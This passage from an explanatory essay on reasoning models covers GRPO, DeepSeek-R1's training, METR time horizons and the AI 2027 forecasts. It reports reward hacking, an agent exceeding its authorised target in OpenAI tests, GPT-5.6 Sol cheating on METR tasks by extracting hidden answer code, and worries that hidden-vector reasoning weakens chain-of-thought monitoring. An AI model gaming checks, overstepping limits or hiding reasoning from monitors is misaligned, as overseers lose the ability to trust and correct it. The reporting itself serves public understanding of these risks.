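| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore gets a large weight, as does a rare failure. If every attempt fails, each reward equals the mean and all the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens if every attempt succeeds. (The formula would then divide zero by zero. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes that a small constant in the denominator prevents this.)

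This makes the choice of questions important. If a model solves a question 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no correct one 66% of the time, since $0.95^8 = 0.66$. DeepSeek used groups of 16, which lowers the figure to 44%. At a 1% success rate, even groups of 16 contain no correct attempt 85% of the time. Verma treats a reward stuck at zero as a standard problem for small models, and the remedies include ordinary training on good solutions beforehand and partial credit for nearly correct attempts. Like STaR, GRPO needs a model that already succeeds occasionally.

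The score also doesn't show which part of an attempt was good. In the usual form of GRPO, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution becomes more probable along with the step that solved the problem. Over many groups this partly averages out, because detours turn up in wrong attempts too. The signal is still very sparse, because a pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information for an attempt that may be thousands of tokens long. Next-token training, by contrast, supplies a correct token at every position.

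Two further terms keep the updates from going too far. One is a clipping rule based on the ratio between a token's new and old probability. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which applies the algorithm to maths with tools, writes each token's contribution as

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $\rho$ is that ratio. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a positive advantage, raising a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.12 earns the full benefit, and raising it further earns nothing more. DeepSeek set $\epsilon$ to 10 for R1, which is very loose. It found that a lower value discarded the learning signal from too many tokens, while a higher one could make training unstable.

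The other term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek kept this penalty small and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could still change a lot over the course of training. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* omits the penalty.

GRPO's main attraction is that it needs less memory than Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that OpenAI used for its early chatbots. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to estimate partway through an answer how well it will turn out. That estimate is difficult to make for long chains of thought, because the model may later discard what it has written. GRPO instead uses the group's average reward as its baseline. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that this saves the memory for the extra network but requires many more samples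 per question. DeepSeek compared the algorithms on MATH with a smaller model and found that PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO itself is probably not the reason reward training works.

### Why DeepSeek didn't stop at R1-Zero

R1-Zero was good at exams and unpleasant to use. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it was poor at following instructions. DeepSeek-R1, the version for the public, went through a longer sequence of training:

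- DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable chains of thought. These came from R1-Zero's correct solutions, which people and another DeepSeek model had rewritten in a more conversational style.
- A round of reward training followed, with an extra reward for writing the chain of thought in a single language.
- DeepSeek then fine-tuned the model on a mixture of reasoning problems and ordinary material such as writing.
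- A final round of reward training combined automatic checks with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

The version DeepSeek measured after the first step scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero's 77.9%. Later training raised the score to 79.8% in the finished R1. R1's gains over R1-Zero were much larger on other tests. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers to general requests, R1 scored 87.6% and R1-Zero 24.7%.

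Rewarding R1 for sticking to one language slightly reduced its performance, but DeepSeek kept the reward because it made the text easier for people to read. DeepSeek also warned that the first-person, conversational style of R1's reasoning mostly reflects its own design choices. Readers who take the "I" and the self-corrections as signs of a human-like mind are therefore responding partly to those choices.

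DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning problems because it had seen models exploit them during long training runs. It had no alternative for general requests, but it used reward models only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps because using them for longer risked reward hacking. In reward hacking, the model finds ways to score well without doing the task well. Automatic checks also have gaps. Verma describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

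DeepSeek's list of training questions shows what kinds of answers could be checked automatically in early 2025. The list had 26,000 maths problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they were too hard to check.

### What changed and what stayed the same

R1 has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3-Base and differs only in the values of its parameters. It still produces one token at a time and applies the same number of blocks to each.

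Computation per answer increased greatly. DeepSeek's network uses about 74 billion operations per token, estimated at two operations per active parameter. A direct answer of 300 tokens takes about 22 trillion operations, and an attempt of 32,768 tokens takes about 2.4 quadrillion, over 100 times as many.

In his lecture slides *RL for LLMs* (2026), OpenAI researcher Noam Brown describes spending more on each answer as a new dimension for scaling. Training costs had grown rapidly, but a ChatGPT query without reasoning cost less than a penny, so there was a lot of room to spend more.

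| | Predictive model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Assign high probability to the next token of existing text | Get a high average score for its own attempts |
| Data | Trillions of tokens of text | A base model, plus questions with an automatic check (about 80,000 for R1) |
| Feedback per attempt | The correct token at every position | Usually one score for the whole attempt |
| Cost per answer | Low, and mostly unrelated to difficulty | Higher and variable, sometimes by a factor of 100 |
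| Typical failures | Repeats common errors; loses track in problems with many dependent steps | Writes too much on easy questions; exploits flaws in the scoring; improves less where no reliable check exists |

Most chatbots before 2024 fall between the two columns, since their developers had also trained them on human preferences.

Users may also never see much of what the model writes. OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought and showed a summary written by the model. It gave several reasons, including competitive advantage. It also wanted to monitor the chain for signs of problems such as attempts to manipulate the user. OpenAI argued that this would work only if it did not train the chain to comply with its policies, because the model might then learn to write acceptable reasoning regardless of what led to its answer.

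DeepSeek published R1's parameters, so anyone can read its full chain of thought, but its safety reward covered the reasoning as well as the answer. By OpenAI's argument, rewarding the reasoning in this way makes it less reliable evidence of what the model is doing. Even without such a reward, a chain of thought is useful for monitoring only if it faithfully reflects how the model reaches its answer, and OpenAI stated that it was assuming this faithfulness.

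### Choosing how much to write

A reasoning model can end its reasoning by generating an end marker, so it needs no separate controller to decide when it has done enough. The model gives this marker some probability at every position, and reward training changes that probability as it does any other. *What is neuralese and why is it bad?* (Linch, 2026) describes the model as writing and rereading until it is fairly confident or hits a limit.

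Developers can also adjust how much a model reasons. OpenAI's o1 already had an adjustable setting for test-time compute in 2024, and OpenAI ran most of its o1 tests at the maximum. DeepSeek wrote short example chains of thought for sums as easy as 1 + 2 to encourage R1 to be brief. R1 used fewer tokens on simple tasks, but DeepSeek still found cases of "overthinking".

This isn't surprising, because a correct answer earned R1-Zero the same score after 500 tokens as after 30,000. One remedy is to penalise length. With a penalty of 0.00001 points per token, the short solution would score 0.995 and the long one 0.70, so GRPO would favour the short one. But too large a penalty would teach the model to give up on hard problems.

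The formula can also encourage long answers. The version of GRPO used in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* averages over the tokens in each attempt, so a wrong attempt of 10,000 tokens pushes down each of its tokens only a tenth as hard as a wrong attempt of 1,000 tokens. Verma credits a variant called Dr. GRPO with finding and removing this bias. Growth in answer length during training is therefore weak evidence on its own that a model has learned to do more useful work.

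By 2026, better models were sometimes also faster. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's release post for its September 2026 model, compares the model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, and Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. More time helps a given model, but time per task is a poor guide to which of two models is better.

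### Training agents by reward

A model can answer an exam question in one uninterrupted piece of writing, but an agent has to act and respond to what happens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a model plus a "harness", the ordinary software around it. The model writes a request, for example to search the web or run a program. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This repeats until the task is finished.

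At release, DeepSeek-R1 couldn't use tools such as search engines or calculators, and DeepSeek had done little reward training on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate. The company thought tool use would be fairly easy to add. GRPO also works for training agents: it can sample several complete runs, score the outcomes and compute advantages as before. The runs now include text that the model didn't write, such as search results, which the training software has to leave out of the update.

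Cost is a bigger difficulty. DeepSeek used 512 attempts for each update, 16 at each of 32 questions. If each attempt were a 40-minute computer task, one update would need 341 hours of agent time. Running the attempts in parallel would save time, but the computing would still cost money. The feedback is also sparser, because a run that may include hundreds of actions gets only one score at the end.

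A reward that scores only the final result doesn't constrain how the agent gets there. Verma found that a small search agent spammed its search tool when no part of the reward addressed that behaviour. The stakes are higher with more capable agents. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. The improvement is large, though one test can't cover every way an agent might overstep.

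### Reasoning in internal vectors

Written text carries little information from one pass of the network to the next. The network's final vector, or list of numbers, for a position often has thousands of entries, but the next pass receives only one chosen token from it. With the 50,257-token vocabulary that Kaplan and colleagues used, that choice carries at most 15.6 bits.

Researchers have tried two main ways around this. One is to feed the final vector back into the network in place of a token, so the model can take several steps without writing anything. *Training large language models to reason in a continuous latent space*, by Hao and colleagues, describes this design. The other is a looped transformer, which runs the same blocks several times before it outputs a token. AI safety researchers often use "neuralese" to mean reasoning in vectors that people can't read.

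Much work in 2026 explored reasoning in hidden vectors instead of written steps. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) proposes replacing written steps with loops, and *Looped Transformers* (2026) cites studies of how looped models scale and of rewarding their hidden steps as well as the final outcome. It is less clear whether the vectors do the same job as written steps. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) cites a paper whose title is a question about whether latent tokens "think" and another on the fundamental limits of latent reasoning.

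Reward training fits reasoning in text more naturally than reasoning in hidden vectors. GRPO needs attempts that differ and the probability of each choice in them, and sampling tokens provides both. Feeding a vector straight back into the network involves no random choice, so every attempt would go through the same hidden steps unless the developer added noise. Looped transformers avoid this problem because they still output tokens, so ordinary reward training can adjust the looped blocks.

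In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique behind the performance of OpenAI's new Astra model would also make it reveal less of its "thinking". *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reported that an anonymous source had identified the technique as "recurrent depth", another name for a looped transformer. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

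Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny the use of recurrence. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that Pachocki said OpenAI is committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable.

If Pachocki's ratio is right, Astra still has to write down most of a long computation. A chain of 10,000 tokens lets a model carry out 10,000 passes in sequence, and doubling the depth of each pass only doubles the total sequential computation. But some steps that once had to be written down could now happen inside a single pass, where a monitor would not see them. The precedent is a greater worry, because vectors could carry far more than words, every company has a commercial reason to get more out of a smaller model, and there is no obvious depth at which a developer would have to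 stop. Hashim reports that some researchers oppose any step, however small, that weakens monitoring for the sake of performance.

### Do these models still "just predict the next word"?

The phrase describes R1's output as accurately as it describes an ordinary chatbot's, but it gives very little information about ability. Similarly, a chess program outputs one move at a time, but that doesn't show how well it plays.

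The training data is a better argument for the view that little has changed. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. Even if every attempt had run to the length limit, the model would have written only about 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the 14.8 trillion its base model had trained on. Nearly all the text the network learned from therefore existed before reward training began, and DeepSeek says the base model had seen a great deal of reasoning in maths and code. Researchers still disagree about whether reward training adds abilities or mostly brings out those the base model already had.

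Reward training gives R1-Zero a different objective from predicting text. As with chatbots trained on human preferences, its attempts have no existing text to match, so its probabilities are better understood as a strategy for reaching a correct answer than as predictions. They may be far from how any person would continue the text, as its mixing of English and Chinese showed.

Some models are hard to classify as either reasoning or predictive. DeepSeek trained several smaller models to imitate R1's reasoning, a process called distillation, and they outperformed the ordinary chat versions of the same models. They learned by predicting the next token of text that a model trained by reward had written. R1's base model, V3-Base, may also have learned from such text, to a lesser extent. DeepSeek acknowledges that its web data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and Science News'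 *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* points out that this could have helped V3-Base guess well before its reward training began. As more of the web comes from models trained by reward, a new model trained only to predict that text will learn some of their reasoning habits.

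## The first forecasts built on reasoning models (2024 to 2025)

Before reasoning models, the best-known forecast of advanced AI was based on the growth of computing power and had no separate step for learning to reason. Forecasters began to add such a step in mid-2024. They argued that training by reward would produce agents, that agents would automate AI research, and that automated research would lead to superintelligence within a few years.

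### Cotra's forecast from computing power

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) when someone could first afford to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. TAI is a less demanding threshold than superintelligence, because a very large number of human-level systems might meet it.

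Cotra assumed that the human brain performs roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second and that a transformative model would need a similar amount of computation to run. She then made several estimates of the computation needed to train it. The lowest was what one brain performs while growing up, which is $10^{24}$ operations (a billion seconds at $10^{15}$ operations per second). The highest was what all animal nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about $10^{41}$ operations. The estimates she trusted most lay in between and were based on how much data neural networks of a given size need. Finally, she projected chip prices, algorithms and budgets to find the year when each amount would become affordable. Her median was around 2050, and in 2022 she brought it forward to around 2040.

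Much depends on what Cotra called the horizon length, which is how long a model has to act before it gets useful feedback. In her estimates from neural networks, the computation needed for training rises in proportion to the horizon length, so training with feedback every hour takes 3,600 times as much computation as training with feedback every second. Next-token training is at the low end of the range, and rewarding an agent for a day's work is near the high end. Cotra was unsure how far short-horizon training on text would carry over to long tasks. DeepSeek-R1's small set of training questions is some evidence that it carries over well, at least for problems the length of an exam question.

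In a forecast of this kind, a new training method counts only as algorithmic progress, so it can change the predicted date but not the argument behind it.

### Reasoning as a rung on the ladder

Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had shown its staff a scale of five levels: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. A reasoner solves problems about as well as someone with a doctorate but no tools. An agent takes actions for a user, an innovator helps to invent things, and AI at the fifth level can do the work of an organisation. OpenAI told staff that it was at level 1 and close to level 2. After OpenAI released o1 that September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had reached level 2 and that level 3 would follow relatively quickly.

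The scale is based on the assumption that each level makes the next one easier. This is plausible for agents, because a system that can't plan or notice its own mistakes will fail partway through a long job. But the scale came without dates or tests, and even its top level falls short of superintelligence as defined here.

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that computing power for training was growing by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of three) per year and that better algorithms were adding as much again. He projected that the two together would give about 100,000 times the "effective compute" of GPT-4 by the end of 2027. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a bright high-school student, and argued that another jump of the same size could produce a model that could do an AI researcher's work.

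Aschenbrenner treated reasoning as a form of "unhobbling", or removing limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has. He estimated that a person thinks at about 100 tokens per minute. GPT-4 could make good use of a few hundred tokens, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought. A model that could use a million would have the equivalent of 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work. He expected a fairly small amount of further training to make much of this possible. o1 came out three months after his forecast.

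From there he argued that companies could run the equivalent of 100 million automated researchers, which might make ten years of algorithmic progress in one year. He argued that this would make superintelligence likely by the end of the decade.

Aschenbrenner was right that models would soon learn to use far more tokens, but his conversion from tokens to human time was too generous. By his conversion, an answer of 5,000 tokens, well within the range DeepSeek-R1-Zero reached, would count as 50 minutes of thought, while students taking the AIME have about 12 minutes per problem. The school-age comparison is also only a loose description of how the models seemed to users, so it can't show that another factor of 100,000 would produce a researcher.

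### Why reward might go further than imitation

Dean Ball made a more cautious case in *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, published in The New Atlantis in summer 2024. Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expected diminishing returns, arguing that a model that predicts human text can only become a better approximation of what people already know. Ball replied that this described companies' training methods less and less accurately. He argued that ChatGPT had already departed from pure prediction and that more reinforcement learning would move models further from it.

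Ball's main example came from nuclear fusion. Researchers at Princeton trained one network to predict when the magnetic field in a reactor would tear. They then trained a second network by reinforcement learning to adjust the field, using the first network's predictions to grade it. Although nobody programmed the laws of physics into it, it modelled this part of the reactor's behaviour better than earlier simulations that used them. Ball asked whether the same approach could work for writing code or planning experiments.

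Ball saw that human ratings would be a poor reward for this purpose because they are expensive, they encourage flattery, and people can't reliably grade work that is beyond them. He therefore expected AI systems to supply more of the feedback, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where a model critiques and grades answers according to written principles. He forecast another leap soon but left open whether it would lead towards general intelligence.

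The leap came within months, though at least one developer, DeepSeek, used a simpler method, with automatic checks instead of AI graders. These checks removed the need to find a trustworthy grader, but only for questions whose answers a program can check.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, built its forecast around that restriction in early 2025. It argued that reinforcement learning has much more potential to take a model past human level than training on human text does. Its precedent was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol after a rapid increase in computing power. Spending on reinforcement learning also had room to grow by several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI estimated that this training cost about $1 million for R1, while leading companies often spent tens of millions on next-token training.

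The argument depends on results being easy to check. In Go, a program can determine who won with very little computation, so a model can learn from millions of attempts. Epoch AI expected reasoning models to become superhuman at what it called pure reasoning tasks, where the training text already contains the relevant knowledge and checking a solution takes little computation. It gave a 3 in 5 chance that by the end of 2027 an AI would beat any individual human mathematician at proving or disproving arbitrary statements, given 30 days for each statement.

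It expected slower progress on most paid work, such as video editing, where the skill of judging each cut is hardly written down and feedback is slow and expensive. For the same reason, it did not expect reasoning models to fully automate AI research within a few years, since much of that research depends on experimental results.

Ball and Epoch AI agreed that imitation no longer limited what AI models could do. But Aschenbrenner's path to superintelligence depends on automating AI research, which Epoch AI considered largely outside the area where reward training works best. If Epoch AI was right, superhuman mathematics could arrive years before an AI that improves itself.

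### METR's time horizons

None of these forecasts had a good measure of how far agents had come. Exam scores were little help, since a model that answers a hard question in one go may still fail at an afternoon's programming. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed measuring AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the procedure:

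1. Contractors with about five years' experience on average attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each task length.
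4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. It can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off. With $\beta = 1$ and a horizon of two hours, the agent succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. This is close to the real pattern. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons at two doublings, so an agent needs about 14 months of progress to do reliably what it can now do half the time.

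A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the agent is usually several times faster. Its chance of success varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of around that length it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. If the trend continued, within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month. They attributed the growth mainly to improvements in reliability, recovery from mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use.

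METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis with 228 tasks instead of 170. The last column below converts the new doubling times into growth per year.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

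(For the oldest models, METR carried its original estimates over into the revised trend.)

The long trend began with GPT-2, years before anyone trained a reasoning model, so reinforcement learning can't explain all of it. But the faster growth since 2024 coincides with reasoning models and with training for agents. The speedup could be lasting, or it could be a one-off gain from a new method. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets.

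The forecast date depends heavily on the choice of trend. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and a working month of 167 hours is 6.5 doublings longer. AI would reach a one-month horizon in early 2029 if the horizon doubles every seven months, or in late 2026 if it doubles every 89 days.

### Objections to the measure, and its state in late 2026

People most often misread the chart as showing that AI will soon replace office workers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the way people share it online, often with that suggestion, and METR itself warns against this reading. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a program can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Its contractors are also more like new hires than employees who know the project, so such an employee might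 finish an eight-hour task in much less time. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their performance fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

This objection is especially important for reasoning models because companies train them, and METR tests them, on tasks that a program can check. A rising horizon is therefore good evidence of progress on such tasks but much weaker evidence of progress on other work.

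The growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's revision cut its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend since 2023 steeper. The estimates are least certain for long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729.

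Horizons also became harder to estimate as fewer tasks remained that models failed. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing one mistake in its curve-fitting had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), published in October, reanalysed METR's data with different statistical models and questioned how useful horizons are as a measure of capability.

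By the time of METR's February 2026 progress report, models had nearly saturated the revised set of tasks. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The following month METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours if it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust, but based on other evidence it believed the model was not far beyond its rivals.

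In late 2026, the time horizon is still a useful record of progress on tasks that take people up to about a day. It can no longer show whether the fast trend has continued, which is what forecasters most want to know. METR could add longer tasks, but paying people to spend weeks on each one is slow and expensive.

### The chain of events in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a month after METR published its trend, when the trend's limits were still far off. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. Scott Alexander, one of its writers, summarised the forecast in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten: agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, coding agents speed up AI research in 2027, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028.

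In the story, OpenBrain's agents make its algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026. Their successor learns almost continuously by reinforcement learning on games, coding and research tasks, and triples the pace. In March 2027 the company uses these agents to build a "superhuman coder", which programs as well as the best human but much faster, and runs 200,000 copies of it. Human researchers still choose what to investigate, because the AI's research taste has been harder to train.

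Two invented breakthroughs make this possible. One is reasoning in hidden vectors, and the other is a loop in which a model uses a lot of computation to find better answers, then learns to produce answers of that quality directly. STaR and AlphaGo are earlier examples of such a loop, and both had an easy way to tell success from failure. The scenario assumes that by 2027 models judge subjective work well enough for the loop to improve them at many other tasks. Epoch AI doubted this step, and the rest of the scenario depends on it.

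Kokotajlo and Lifland modelled what would follow a superhuman coder in March 2027 if computing power for training stayed constant. For each milestone, they estimated how long human researchers would need to reach the next one without AI help, and divided that time by a speed-up from AI. A speed-up of 5 means one week with AI yields as much algorithmic progress as five weeks without it.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Model's median date (80% interval) | Human-only time to next milestone | Speed-up |
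|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Assumed | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 19 years | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 95 years | 250 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | – | 2,000 |

The speed-up grows gradually between milestones. Going from a superhuman researcher to a superintelligent one would take 19 years at human speed, but the speed-up rises from 25 times to 250 times over that stretch. At 79 times, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, the 19 years shrink to about three months.

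Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for bottlenecks. They assumed that a superhuman coder would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster, but that researchers would still have to wait for experiments and interpret the results, so the overall speed-up is only 5 times. The figure of 25 times for a superhuman researcher is based largely on AI researchers' answers to questions about hypothetical situations.

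They also considered how a coder might fail to become a researcher. They gave a 30% chance that closing the gap would be a scientific problem, for example because test suites can grade code but nothing comparable can grade research. Even then, they guessed that people working without AI would need about 5 years, with a range of 2 to 15. The later gaps are much less certain. Their 80% interval for the final one runs from 2.4 to a million human years, so the table's dates in 2027 and 2028 come from the middle of an extremely wide distribution.

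A detailed story is also less likely than any one of its parts. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goal that the scenario's AI develops, because any specific guess about it is likely to be wrong.

### How the model reached 2027

The date of the superhuman coder came from a separate model. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used two methods. The simpler one extends METR's curve from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 1.5 months on an extended version of METR's tasks. Lifland chose 10 years, mainly to allow for the gap between tidy test tasks and real work.

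The other method starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks, then adds time for what the benchmark leaves out. Lifland's median estimates included 18 months of progress at the 2024 rate for longer tasks, 3 months for large codebases and 6 months for working from vague instructions without tests. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated 18 months for the last of these, which matters most for models trained on automatic checks. Lifland acknowledged that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him, while the effect on real work had fallen short of his expectations.

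After considering other factors, Lifland gave a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder, Jurkovic 2028 and FutureSearch 2033. In their models, 2027 was among the most likely single years, but all three medians were later, which many readers of the scenario missed.

### titotal's criticism and the reply

The most detailed attack came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym. titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, concentrated on the shape of the curve. Lifland had given a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that horizons would grow "superexponentially", which in the model means that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is then finite:

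$$4.5 + 4.5(0.9) + 4.5(0.9)^2 + \dots = \frac{4.5}{0.1} = 45 \text{ months}.$$

Every such curve reaches an infinite horizon about 45 months after early 2025, around the end of 2028, whatever the starting horizon. Getting from 15 minutes to Lifland's 10 working years takes 16.3 doublings, which would take 73 months at a constant pace but takes 37 with shrinking doublings. If the starting horizon were 15 nanoseconds, too short for an AI to do anything useful, the same curve would take only 8 months longer. The forecast in these runs therefore depends mostly on the assumed 10% shrinkage and hardly at all on the measured ability of current AI.

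titotal found little support for that figure. The model treated it as certain, although it was one of the most influential numbers. Lifland and Jurkovic had suggested that going from one-month to two-month tasks is easier than going from one day to two, but offered no measurements. Faster growth since 2024 could equally mean a steady exponential at a new rate. titotal also found that the model fitted past data poorly and that parts of the code did not match the published description.

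The AI Futures Project admitted several errors in its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. A bug had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder, and fixing it made the median about 9 months later. The corrections, along with improvements suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the group's own, moved Lifland's median under the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

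The group stood by superexponential growth and said it should have given that possibility more weight. METR measures horizons against people, so an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible with a finite amount of progress, growth must become faster than exponential at some point. The group added that very long tasks require similar skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that learns to handle a year's work may need little further improvement to handle two years' work.

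This argument shows that the curve has to steepen if AI is going to surpass people at everything, but not when the steepening starts or how fast it happens. The forecast depends on both, so titotal's criticism holds on those points. Lifland had already partly accepted it in May 2025, when he changed the model so that superexponential growth became more likely as horizons lengthened.

They also disagreed about whether such models are worth publishing. titotal thought that precise dates based on weak foundations encourage overconfidence, and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project answered that people already have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines, such as whether to start law school, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. It compared the scenario to a military wargame, which can be useful preparation even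 if the war never happens. Publishing the code allowed critics to find the bug.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with a new one that predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did, partly because it assumed smaller speed-ups before that point.

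## Whether reward training adds abilities or selects existing ones (2025 to 2026)

Forecasters disagreed about what reward training does to a model. Aschenbrenner expected it to bring out abilities that models already had, while Epoch AI and *AI 2027* expected it to extend them. If reward training only makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably, then the base model limits what the training can achieve. Researchers have been trying to settle the question since early 2025, mostly with small open models.

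### Comparing models over many attempts

The usual test is to give the same problems to a base model and the reasoning model trained from it, then compare their pass@k (the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts) at $k = 1$ and at a large $k$, such as 256 or 1,024. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k at large $k$ measures coverage, meaning how many problems a model can solve at all.

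Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@256 is almost exactly 100%. After training, it solves six of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the other four. Pass@1 is now 54%, and pass@256 is 60%.

Coverage is imperfect evidence of new abilities. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing all of 256 attempts. If the trained model then solves the problem regularly, training may appear to have added an ability when it only made a rare solution common.

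### Base models ahead at large k

Yue, Chen and colleagues ran this comparison on mathematics, programming and questions about images in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The trained models were ahead at $k = 1$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and maths questions, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at $k = 128$.

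They also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through training on 2,000 olympiad-level maths problems, and tested it on 821 similar problems that it hadn't trained on:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Unseen problems, pass@1 | Unseen problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
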